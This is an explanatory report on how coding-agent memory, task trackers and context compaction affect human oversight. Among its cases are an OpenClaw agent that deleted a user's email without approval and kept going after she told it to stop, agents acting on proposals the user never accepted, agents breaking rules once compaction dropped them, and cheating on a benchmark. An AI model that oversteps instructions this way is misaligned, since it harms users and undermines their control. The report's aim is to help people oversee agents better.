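| Command | What it removes |
|---|---|
| `bd compact` | The separate database commits from more than 30 days ago, which it merges into one |
| `bd flatten` | All commit history, leaving only the current data |
| `bd gc` | Tasks that closed more than 90 days ago, and then old commits |
| `bd admin cleanup` | All closed tasks, unless the user sets a minimum age |
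| `bd purge` | Closed short-lived tasks, with their events and comments |

`bd admin compact` and `bd compact` are easy to confuse. `bd admin compact` shortens tasks and keeps the originals, while `bd compact` leaves the tasks alone but merges commits, which removes the record of how the tasks changed. The audit events should survive because they are rows in the database, but a supervisor can no longer see what a whole task looked like on a given day. `bd gc` goes further and, by default, also deletes old tasks. Beads labels `bd flatten` the "nuclear option" and warns that it can't be reversed.

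These clean-up commands don't run automatically, and all of them offer a preview. But an agent with access to `bd` can run them too, and several accept a `--force` option that skips confirmation. An investigator looking into work from four months ago may therefore find no record of it, even though nobody meant to hide anything. A full backup with `bd backup` before each clean-up would prevent this.

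### The text export and stealth mode

Most people will find it easier to read a text file than to query a Dolt database. Beads can export its tasks to `.beads/issues.jsonl`, a file with one JSON record per line. The export is off by default. When it is on, Beads updates the file after changes, but at most once a minute.

According to the README for Beads' *bd*, the file leaves out the commit history, the database's branches and every table except the one for tasks. It can show that the rounding task is closed, but not that an agent closed it, reopened it and closed it again. Importing the file can add and update tasks, but when a task is missing from the file, its absence doesn't show whether somebody deleted it or never exported it.

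Beads' *Sync Concepts* lists backup among the export's uses, but the README and the help text for `bd init` both tell users not to rely on it for that. The README's advice is sounder, given what the file omits.

Even in the ordinary setup, Dolt stores tasks in a part of the git repository separate from the project's files, so a colleague who reviews agent A's code in a pull request won't see the task, its closing note or the link to the discount problem. The colleague can fetch the tasks with `bd dolt pull`.

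Stealth mode removes this option. Running `bd init --stealth` creates a private tracker and lists its files in a local git setting, so git ignores them on that machine and no shared file changes. Beads' *bd init* recommends this for personal use that doesn't affect other people on the project. Beads' *Stealth mode* states that nothing synchronises, and suggests the mode for privacy and for projects where adding the tracker's files "would be controversial".

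There is nothing wrong with keeping a personal to-do list private, but when the list directs an agent, colleagues can't see it any more than they can see Claude Code's auto memory, and they may not know it exists. The list is also easy to lose because it is stored on one machine with no automatic backup. Contributor mode keeps the planning out of the shared project but stores it in a separate repository that can synchronise.

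### Complaints, and how the makers answer them

Some of the complaints concern lost data. *Introducing Proxied-Server Mode in Beads* (2026), by DoltHub, the company that makes Dolt, describes Beads as "entirely vibe-coded" and says it "hasn't always been the most stable tool", though a large effort has gone into fixing this in recent releases. The admission is more credible because DoltHub has an interest in Beads succeeding.

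A third-party guide, *Beads Migration to Embedded Mode (bd 1.0+)*, describes one such fault. Version 1.0 could not read some older backups, and restoring one into a new database left the database empty even though the command reported success. The guide's simplest remedy was to import the tasks from the JSONL file, although that export isn't meant to be a backup. Users who move between versions can catch this failure by counting the restored tasks before they delete the old copy.

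The atomic claim prevents two agents from starting the same task, provided that they use it instead of setting the status by hand. Hash identifiers make it unlikely that two tasks will share an ID, but the stealth-mode guide warns that this can still happen when a user combines tasks created on two unconnected machines. The project's FAQ now describes Beads as stable in its core functions and in production use, and advises users to keep backups, as with any tracker.

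Another criticism is that Beads is only a ticketing tool under a new name. In latchkey's *Beads*, a Hacker News discussion of the project, one commenter found it hard to tell from the long README what problem Beads solved and how it differed from existing tools. Others objected to the marketing hyperbole. The project's own FAQ recommends Beads for home renovations because it "is just an issue tracker".

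The makers reply that GitHub Issues and Jira suit human teams who work in a browser, while agents need a store that works offline, keeps its own version history and gives the same answer to the same query. Beads can also exchange tasks with both services. The critics are right that tasks, statuses and dependencies are old ideas. Beads mostly adds ways for agents to use them. An agent can claim a task so that no other agent takes it, and each new session automatically receives the rules and saved notes.

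Designing for agents has drawbacks for people, though. Beads has more than 100 subcommands, and Yegge, quoted in Willison (2026), says that this command line "isn't for humans; it's for agents". Yegge watched which commands agents wrongly assumed existed, then added them. A supervisor who wants a web page or an email when a task changes has to use other developers' tools or connect Beads to a tracker that has these features.

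Some developers may also dislike the changes Beads makes during setup. By default, `bd init` creates or edits AGENTS.md and installs git hooks and integrations for Claude Code and Codex. `bd setup claude` adds a section to CLAUDE.md. The suggested text for AGENTS.md includes an instruction to use `bd remember` instead of creating MEMORY.md files, which moves an agent's notes from a file that anyone can open to a database that people need a command to read.

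*beads_rust 0.5.12*, a rewrite of the tool in Rust, describes itself as "Non-Invasive by Default" and leaves committing to the user. That suggests demand for a tool that interferes less, but it doesn't show how many users are dissatisfied. The original lets people decline most of the changes, with `--skip-agents` for the instruction files and integrations and `--skip-hooks` for the git hooks. Beads' *Git integration* says that its hooks preserve anything a developer already had in the same files, and that a hook that runs too long doesn't stop the commit.

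A hook adds the output of `bd prime` to the session, so the text is less visible to colleagues than an edit to a tracked instruction file. A supervisor can run the command to read the text, or replace it with a file named `.beads/PRIME.md`.

### No measured benefit so far

Beads' own documentation makes strong claims but includes no controlled comparison of agents with and without the tool. Its *Quick Start* says that with the ready set, "The agent picks the right task every time." In the invoicing example, that was true only because agent A remembered to add a link. The early README also reports that agents enjoy working with Beads, but a model's favourable remarks about a tool don't show how well the model works with it.

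Beads had about 20,000 GitHub stars by April 2026, according to Dark Factory KB's *Beads*, a set of notes on Yegge's blog posts. That many stars suggests that many developers probably find the tool useful, or at least interesting, but it doesn't show whether their agents finish more work with Beads than they would with a well-kept markdown file.

A fair test would give the same model the same long projects with each kind of store, then count finished tasks, duplicated work and problems that agents noticed but never reported. The test would need repeating as models improve, because parts of a tracker could become unnecessary, as parts of Anthropic's harness did.

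### Built-in lists, shared files and Gas Town

Remote OpenClaw's *Beads* compares Beads with TodoWrite, a task list built into Claude Code that lasts for one conversation and suits simple sequences of steps. It recommends Beads if you will still need the context in two weeks, and TodoWrite if you won't. The comparison is not evidence that Anthropic drew on Beads for its own task lists.

Several agents can also share work without a database. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment in which parallel agents built a C compiler and claimed their tasks through files. A person can inspect these claims with any text editor. But plain files don't calculate which tasks are ready to start, so the agents or the people in charge have to work that out themselves.

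By contrast, Yegge's Gas Town, a system that runs many agents on top of Beads, uses the tracker for far more than project tasks. According to Dark Factory KB, it also stores as beads the agents' messages to one another, the instructions they hand over, and the rounds of a background process that checks on the system. Gas Town's *Dolt Storage Architecture* describes an events table with fields for the actor and the old and new values, and an interactions table with fields for the model, the prompt and the response.

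This could give a supervisor a much better record, with a task and the conversation about it in one place. It also makes the choice of what to delete more important. The Beads FAQ recommends short-lived tasks for routine work such as health checks, and *bd purge* describes these as having "no value once closed". But if a group of agents went wrong overnight, the deleted checks might have shown an investigator when the trouble started.

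## Claude's memory stores and the process that rewrites them

Unlike Beads, which uses a database, two Anthropic products keep an agent's notes in text files. Claude Code writes its notes, called auto memory, to a folder on the developer's machine. Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's infrastructure, uses memory stores that many sessions can share.

In both products, Claude chooses what to save while it is still working. Anthropic's engineering post *The components of agent memory* opens with the difficulty this creates, that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Notes therefore accumulate, and some turn out to be trivial, outdated or wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic launched dreaming, a process that reads past sessions and rewrites the stored notes. This kind of process is generally called consolidation.

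### How Claude Code writes and loads a note

Claude Code has no fixed schedule for writing notes. According to Anthropic, Claude saves something when it judges that a future conversation could use it, and some sessions produce no notes at all. It saves four kinds:

- the user's role, expertise and working preferences
- corrections from the user, and approaches the user has confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and git history don't show
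- where to find outside information, such as an issue tracker

Claude is meant to leave out of its notes anything it can work out from the code or that is already in CLAUDE.md. This keeps the folder small, but it also means many of the notes concern things a reviewer can't check against the code, such as a decision somebody made in conversation.

Each memory has its own file, and a file called MEMORY.md serves as the index. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines of the index or the first 25 KB, whichever is less. Claude opens the other files only when it thinks it needs them. If the index grows past the limit, the harness prompts Claude to shorten it, because later sessions would load only the part within the limit.

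A supervisor who reads the whole folder therefore knows what a session could have learned from it, but not which notes the session opened. The screen shows messages such as "Recalled 2 memories" during a session, which helps only if someone is watching. Helper agents usually don't receive the notes of the main agent that started them, so a correction saved in memory may not affect their work.

The harness also timestamps each note when Claude writes it. The timestamp shows only when Claude last wrote the file, although Anthropic presents it as a sign of how current the fact is. If Claude rewords a year-old note today, the note gets today's date even if nobody has checked the fact again.

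### Stores that several agents share

A memory store in Managed Agents is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the agent reads and edits the store with its usual file tools, and the harness adds a short description of each store to the agent's instructions. A session can use up to eight stores.

Sessions that share a store see each other's changes. If one agent on the invoicing project records that the integration tests need `make test-int`, another agent can read that note mid-session. A mistaken note spreads just as easily, and *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of third-party notes, warns that hostile text from a web page could enter a store in the same way.

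Agents can write to a store by default, but a developer can make it read-only for a given session. The file system then rejects any writes. This protects the store much more firmly than a sentence in a prompt protects Anthropic's feature list. A company could attach its coding standards to every session as a read-only store and give each project a separate store for new notes.

Two programs may also try to edit the same note at once. To prevent one from erasing the other's work, a program can send a hash of the text it read along with its edit. The service rejects the edit if the stored text has changed since then. This check doesn't stop two agents from writing contradictory notes in different files.

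Every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can edit, and Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a field that identifies who made the change. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. Because the session's event record includes its reads and writes, a reviewer can find the conversation around a suspicious note and check which notes an agent opened before it did something unexpected. Anthropic documents a modification time for Claude Code's local notes but no comparable history.

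The service may delete old versions of a note after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of notes that still exist. Deleting a note leaves its versions in place for that period, but deleting the whole store removes them all. There is no restore command, so a developer undoes a change by copying the older text back. A developer can redact an old version, for example to remove a leaked password. An investigator can still see who changed the note and when, but not what the redacted version contained.

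### What happens in a dream

On 6 May, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the launch of dreaming from Anthropic's developer conference. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces the same launch but is dated 19 May. A news report is unlikely to predate the event it covers, so 6 May is probably the correct launch date.

A dream starts from one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process copies the store, and then a model the developer selects reorganises the copy. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. This typically takes a few minutes to a few hours. AI Learning, a third-party course, describes a separate agent for each transcript and a coordinating agent that combines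 their findings.

Reading many sessions together can reveal patterns that no single agent would notice. If five agents each spent half an hour on the same connection error, a dream could identify the common cause and record the command that avoids it.

The dream leaves the original store unchanged and produces a separate one, which the developer can attach to future sessions or discard. If a dream fails or somebody cancels it, the partly written output remains available to inspect. Each dream runs as its own session, and its transcript stays available afterward, so a reviewer can see what the model read and wrote.

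Developers can give a dream general instructions, such as to focus on coding style or leave certain content unchanged. Instructions to change one particular sentence usually have no effect, so someone who finds a single wrong entry should edit it directly.

According to Anthropic's announcement, updates can be automatic or reviewed by a human. The technical documentation describes the output as a separate store that has to be attached to a session, so "automatic" probably means that a program attaches the new store without anyone reading it.

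Dreaming is still a research preview, and Anthropic documents it only for Managed Agents. Tessl, a software company, reported that users had found an "auto dream" switch in Claude Code's memory menu, but the switch wasn't an official feature at the time.

### From a conversation to a rule

A made-up case from the invoicing project shows what can go wrong between the original conversation and the final note. An agent is adding foreign currencies on a branch called `multi-currency`. The integration tests fail because the test database lacks a new table, and the agent proposes skipping them. The developer agrees, but only on this branch and only until a colleague has updated the database. The agent saves this note:

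```
Skip make test-int on multi-currency: test database lacks the new table.
```

A week later, an agent on another branch notes that unit tests are enough for changes to the wording of invoices. A dream then combines the two notes:

```
Invoice changes: unit tests are sufficient. Skip make test-int.
```

| | Conversation | First note | Combined note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The database lacks a table | The database lacks a table | Missing |
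| Scope | One branch, until the update | One branch | All invoice changes |
| Source | The developer's reply | Traceable through the version history | Traceable only through the dream and the older store |

The first note already omitted the developer's time limit. The combined note then stated a temporary exception as a general rule, and nothing in its wording would give a later agent reason to doubt it. Anthropic gives no error rate for dreams, so the example shows only that this could happen.

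A dream could also repair the damage. If its inputs include the original transcript, the model can find the developer's conditions and put them back, which an agent that saw only the two notes couldn't do. But this works only if the transcript still exists and someone included the right session.

Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value works well when a server has moved to a new address, but it creates a similar risk when the newer entry is an exception. If an older note required integration tests before every merge, the model might treat the note about `multi-currency` as a correction and remove the requirement.

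Dream instructions can set conventions for the whole output, so a team could make these errors easier to trace by requiring every entry to name its session, its branch and any end date, though the model may not always follow the instructions. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original store after switching to the new one. Archiving is much safer, because deletion also removes the versions that connect each old note to its session.

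### When nobody agreed to the proposal

In the example, the developer answered the agent, but people often ignore a suggestion and move on to their next request. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what memory systems do with ignored suggestions. The October experiment used personal agents, which handle things like messages and schedules, rather than coding agents.

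The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future cold sales pitches. Each scenario had five versions, for a total of 800 test cases. In four versions, the user accepted the proposal, ignored it, revised it, or limited it to certain situations. In the fifth, the assistant never made the proposal. Each exchange was part of a synthetic history of 18 sessions spread over several months. Weeks after the exchange, something happened that the arrangement would cover. An agent should act on the arrangement if the user had accepted it, and ask the user first if they had ignored the proposal.

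Two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, took part with their own memory systems, and each ran on two models. The middle column below counts pairs of otherwise matching histories in which the agent both acted after acceptance and asked after silence.

| Agent and model | Ignored proposals in memory that were recorded as confirmed | Pairs handled correctly | Increase in ignored proposals carried out when memory was on |
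|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 97% | 21% | 14 points |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 98% | 13% | 11 points |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 86% | 17% | 6 points |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 100% | 6% | 4 points |

The range of 86 to 100 percent covers only the ignored proposals that the agents kept in memory. This is still a serious failure, because once an agent had stored such a proposal, the record almost always presented it as confirmed information or a fact about the user. Someone who audited only the notes would have had no reason to doubt them.

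Keeping the full conversation didn't solve the problem. A model given the complete history had the evidence it needed in 71 percent of the cases it got wrong. Explicitly telling models whether the user had accepted helped more, raising the share of correctly handled pairs from 7 to 41 percent for DeepSeek and from 9 to 34 percent for Qwen, although Gemini stayed near zero.

Chen and colleagues then added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the dialogue supports it. A separate check against the ledger runs before any consequential action. With LangMem, one of the memory systems, unauthorised actions fell from 44 to 8 percent for Qwen and from 30 to 9 percent for DeepSeek.

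These figures may not carry over to coding agents. The researchers used synthetic histories and small, inexpensive models, and they didn't test Claude. Unanswered suggestions are common in coding, though, since agents constantly suggest next steps and developers often answer only the part that interests them. In a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the same researchers found that 24.3 percent of the assistant's proposals received no response. Claude Code's memory is supposed to record approaches that the user has confirmed, which is the right rule, but Anthropic has published no test of how reliably Claude distinguishes them from approaches the user never responded to.

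### When the evidence disappears first

Reading the transcript is the quickest way to settle whether a developer agreed to something, but the transcript may no longer exist. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default. If Claude saved a note on 1 March and nobody continued the session, the transcript would be gone by early April, but the note would still load in the summer.

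The clean-up also removes the session's temporary files, which may include intermediate results and drafts. If a user started or last continued a session in Claude's desktop app, its transcript normally stays until the user sets an age limit.

Some users learned of the default only after losing their history, according to dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing*. Willison (2025) called the setting a "nasty default" and recommended changing the period to 99,999 days, about 274 years.

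However, keeping every transcript is risky, because transcripts are unencrypted text and contain whatever passed through the agent's tools, including any password that a command displayed. Most teams would do better to copy the evidence for important decisions into a permanent place. For example, the note about `multi-currency` could quote the developer's reply, or the developer could put the exception in CLAUDE.md, where colleagues would see it in review.

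Managed Agents, by contrast, keeps transcripts until someone deletes them, but old versions of a note may disappear after 30 days. A reviewer could then read the conversation but might not be able to see how the note's wording changed. Teams that need a longer history have to export the versions.

### Copilot's notes with citations

GitHub chose a different design for Copilot, its coding assistant. Copilot's memories include references to the lines of code that support them, and agents are supposed to check those lines before relying on a memory. GitHub (2026), in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, gives an example in which an agent notices that the same version number appears in three files. It saves a memory like this, shortened here:

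```
fact:      Keep the API version the same in all three files
citations: constants.ts, line 12 (client)
           api.go, line 8 (server)
           api-reference.md, line 37 (manual)
reason:    Mismatched versions can cause failures or subtle bugs
```

When a later session starts, the harness adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt, and the agent opens the lines they cite. If those lines contradict a memory or no longer exist, the agent's instructions encourage it to save a corrected version. If the lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. According to GitHub's announcement of the public preview (2026), memories expire after 28 days, so unused memories should disappear while useful ones can remain.

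Citations help when the code a note describes is gone but the note remains, a problem that Claude's stores don't solve. If a memory about `make test-int` cites the line that defines the command, and a developer removes that line, the broken citation is a clear sign to the next agent that the memory is out of date.

GitHub considered a background service that would merge duplicate memories and resolve conflicting ones, much as a dream does. It decided against this at first because of the engineering work and the cost of running models at GitHub's scale. Agents would also still have had to check memories against their current branch at the time of use, because a memory can be true on one branch and false on another.

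The citations are weaker evidence for rules than for facts. The three lines in GitHub's example show only that the version numbers match. The agent inferred, sensibly, that they have to. A decision such as "skip the integration tests until the database is ready" may have no supporting line of code. The evidence for such a decision is a person's message, so a link to the transcript would be more useful.

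Access to Copilot's memories depends on access to the repository. Copilot creates memories only from the actions of people who can change the code, and the repository's owners can review and delete them. Copilot's coding agent, command-line tool and code reviewer share the same memories.

### Evidence that memory helps

GitHub also published better measurements of Copilot's memory than Anthropic has of dreaming. It compared Copilot with and without memory in everyday use. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83 percent when it didn't. Positive feedback on code review comments rose from 75 to 77 percent with memory. GitHub describes both differences as highly statistically significant but doesn't give the number of pull requests or comments.

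The difference in merges is large enough to matter to a team, but a merge shows only that a developer accepted the code, which may still be incorrect or not closely examined. In a separate test on past pull requests, memory improved the code reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3 percent and its recall (the share of problems it found) by 4 percent. These modest gains are more convincing because GitHub deliberately included many memories from abandoned branches.

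GitHub also planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it doesn't say how many cases it tried. A false memory that cites real, relevant code would be harder to catch.

The most striking claim about dreaming comes from Harvey, which builds AI tools for legal work. According to Anthropic, Harvey's completion rates rose about sixfold "in their tests" as its agents remembered workarounds for file types and tools. Harvey ran the tests itself, and Anthropic, its supplier, announced the result without giving the number of tasks or the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 10 to 60 percent or from 1 to 6 percent. The work was also legal drafting, so the result is weak evidence about coding.

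In an earlier Anthropic test on an internal set of search tasks, a memory tool combined with context editing, which removes old material from the context window, improved performance by 39 percent. Context editing alone improved it by 29 percent. If both figures use the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by only about 8 percent over context editing alone. That would still be useful, but most of the benefit would have come from removing old material.

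None of these tests measured whether people understood the agents' work any better. A memory store that raises the completion rate could still leave a supervisor with less idea of why an agent did something.

### Who should approve a rewrite

The argument for automatic updates is mainly that review takes too long. A dream can read 100 transcripts, and a store can contain up to 10,000 memories. Few teams will read all of that after every dream, and approving changes without reading them provides no protection. Leaving the store unchanged isn't safe either, because outdated and contradictory notes keep misleading agents. A developer can also reverse an automatic update by reattaching the old store, which remains intact.

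But agents may already have acted on the new store by then. A bad rewrite can affect every session that uses the store, and people may not notice for days. If a dream records the wrong test command, the command fails and an agent will probably correct it. Dropping the requirement to run the tests causes no such error, while work goes faster and the completion rate may even improve.

It therefore makes sense to let routine facts update automatically and have a person approve changes to permissions, exceptions and required checks. The reviewer should compare the new store with the old one. The combined note about invoice changes looks reasonable by itself, and only a comparison shows that the words "on multi-currency" are missing. AI Learning describes a view in Anthropic's console that shows such differences.

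Anthropic's permissions can enforce part of this division. A team can put its required checks in a read-only store that only people edit, and never give that store to a dream. Agents can still save notes in their own store that contradict those checks, so a check that must always happen needs a hook.

Developers can attach a store only when they create a session, so a rewritten store doesn't have to reach every agent at once. A team could try the new store on one or two low-risk tasks and read those transcripts before giving it to the other agents.

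## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and instructions lost in summaries

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted email in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people can install on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Yue said the agent lost her instruction because of compaction.

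Coding harnesses also summarise long sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode among those that mostly handle long sessions this way. A developer who tells a coding agent in chat not to touch a database therefore depends, as Yue did, on the summary keeping that instruction.

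### What happened in the inbox

Yue had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well for weeks in a small test inbox.

Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshots, which show the agent running terminal commands to find old messages and delete them. One command, labelled the "nuclear option" in a comment, was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all the processes.

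Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The agent wrote afterward that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. That figure is probably the safest because it comes from an exchange Yue published, but the agent is its only source.

### Whether compaction was the cause

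Yue's posts and screenshots are good evidence of what she asked for and what the agent did, but weaker evidence of the cause. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Krebs on Security (2026) and other outlets relied on the same posts, so they don't independently confirm her explanation. The summary produced by compaction would show whether her instruction was still there, but the screenshots show only commands and chat messages.

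The agent's later reply fits her diagnosis poorly. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't prove that the rule was still in the agent's context before she asked, because her question had just repeated it and a model may agree with what it reads.

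A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one but had not yet worked that out.

A lost instruction also can't explain why her orders to stop failed, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a built-in command, a plain "stop". Her messages all contained other words, so they may not have triggered it.

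### The inbox task repeated 100 times

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the failure Yue described could happen. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was given a mailbox and tools to list, read and delete emails. It was to suggest deletions but not make them until told to. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

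| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated | 13 of 100 |

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8 percent).

Comparing the agent's behavior before and after compaction doesn't fully isolate the effect of compaction, because the message to continue came only afterward and may have encouraged the agent to act. Repeating the rule is a cleaner test because the summaries and mailbox were the same both times. It reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which indicates that the missing rule caused many of the deletions. This makes Yue's diagnosis plausible, though it can't establish what happened in her session.

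### How a summary keeps the goal and drops the prohibition

Suppose a developer on the invoicing service asks an agent to find duplicate invoices and list the ones it would delete, but to delete nothing until the developer has checked the list. Halfway through, the harness compacts the session into this summary:

```
Goal: clean up duplicate invoices
Done: checked January to June, found 212 duplicates
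Next: check July to December, then remove duplicates
```

The summary is short and lets the work continue, but it changes a request for suggestions into a request for deletions. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary likewise changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails.

The prohibition, like a late correction to a plan, may appear only once in the session. Obeying it doesn't change any files, so the agent can work out from its files what it was building, but not that it was supposed to wait.

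Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It may leave out a rule because it can continue without it, even if it can't continue correctly. The researchers' summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models often omitted them anyway.

### Rules lost in coding sessions

The 2025 benchmark MemoryCode used synthetic coding histories spread over several sessions. Experiments from 2026 use newer models and measure what compaction removes.

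Salle and colleagues ran several models in OpenCode on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Another model checked whether each summary included the rules.

| Model | Rules missing from an average summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
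|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and largely agreed with the model's judgements. In most of the disagreements, the model had counted a rule as kept and the researcher had counted it as lost, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

The researchers also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary lost 19 percent of them, or 24.5 percent when a different model judged the summaries. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what not to do or touch.

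Wang and colleagues found much larger losses. They took 126 rules from GitHub issues (written reports of bugs and requests) that coding agents had worked on, and no summarising method kept more than 28.6 percent of them. Most of their summarisers were smaller models with published weights, so the Claude Code sessions are probably a better guide to commercial tools. In Wang and colleagues' controlled tests, rules about how to work were again lost most easily.

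The quality of the finished program doesn't reveal these losses. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the context early or late. Ding and colleagues also warn that a summary can score well on overall recall while missing the one identifier or date that a later action needs.

### The odds over many summaries

Small losses accumulate. If a rule has the same probability *p* of surviving each summary, and each summary is independent of the others, the probability that it survives *n* summaries is *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 14:

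0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

A rule with a 95 percent chance of surviving each summary has slightly less than an even chance of surviving 14. In practice, GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule usually stays lost unless somebody repeats it or the harness reloads it.

The independence assumption is unrealistic because some rules are easier to lose than others. If half of all rules always survived and the other half survived each summary with probability 0.90, the average survival rate for the first summary would still be 0.95, but about 61 percent of the rules would survive 14 summaries.

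The pattern was similar on ProgramBench, where the first summaries kept about 69 percent of the rules, the tenth about 36 percent, and the thirtieth about 12 percent. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, fewer than 3 percent would have remained after ten. These averages combine different models, and only the longest runs reached a thirtieth summary, so they don't give the odds that any particular rule survives.

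### Why a larger context window doesn't settle the matter

A larger context window lets a harness compact less often. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's average fell from about 15 compactions per run to 2. But even one compaction can lose instructions, since the first ProgramBench summary was missing about a third of the rules.

Waiting longer also gives each summary more text to cover. In Wang and colleagues' tests on tool-using agents, about 90 percent of rules survived a single summary of 10,000 tokens of text. At 100,000 tokens, the best open-weight model tested kept 36 percent. Ten summaries that each kept 90 percent would leave about the same share, 35 percent (0.90¹⁰), if they were independent. Wang and colleagues tested only single summaries, not this trade-off over a whole session.

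Even without compaction, an agent can become less likely to follow a rule as its context window fills, as in Thoughtworks' example of the agent that stored a login token in the wrong place.

### When a lost rule becomes a broken one

An agent that has lost a rule may still happen to comply with it. *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) measured how often such agents break the rule. Seven models each received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company or to change databases only in one region. After some unrelated work, a user asked for something the rule prohibited. A program then checked the model's action, so the main result didn't rely on grading by another model.

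None of the models broke the rule when it was visible to them. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of cases overall. The rate ranged from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19 percent and GPT-5.4-mini at 41 percent. Each model's rate comes from only 27 trials, so small differences between models mean little.

Chen also tested whether the agent had merely paid less attention to the rule in a longer text. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed session of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. GLM-5.1 also did much worse with summaries written by DeepSeek than with its own, so a model's good record may depend on which model writes its summaries.

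Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organisation by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules rose by only 6 points. Models often follow general rules, such as not revealing someone's social security number, without being told. A team therefore most needs to protect its own rules. However, Chen deliberately used short summaries. When summaries could run to 300 words, 88 percent of rules survived, compared with 23 percent at 15 words, so a harness that writes longer summaries should lose fewer rules.

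Compaction doesn't explain every broken rule. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, they started before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in the context. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary, in which case the cheating would have caused the omission.

### Reloading the rule

The simplest remedy is to put the rule back after each summary. Chen tested a harness that stores the rule separately and reinserts it word for word, which adds about 47 tokens each time. With this harness, none of the seven models broke the rule after ordinary compaction. Reinserting the rule didn't make the models overcautious either, since three of them completed 99 percent of permitted actions with the reinserted rule, compared with 90 percent when the original rule was still in the conversation.

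Claude Code does something similar when it rereads CLAUDE.md after compaction. After Yue's incident, the OpenClaw agent wrote its new approval rule into MEMORY.md, and Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file survives compaction. But a file on disk helps only if the harness reloads it or the agent opens it again. In Chen's tests, the harness left the system message intact, and rules placed there suffered no loss. When a rule entered the conversation as a memory entry and the harness then summarised it, violations rose by 45 points.

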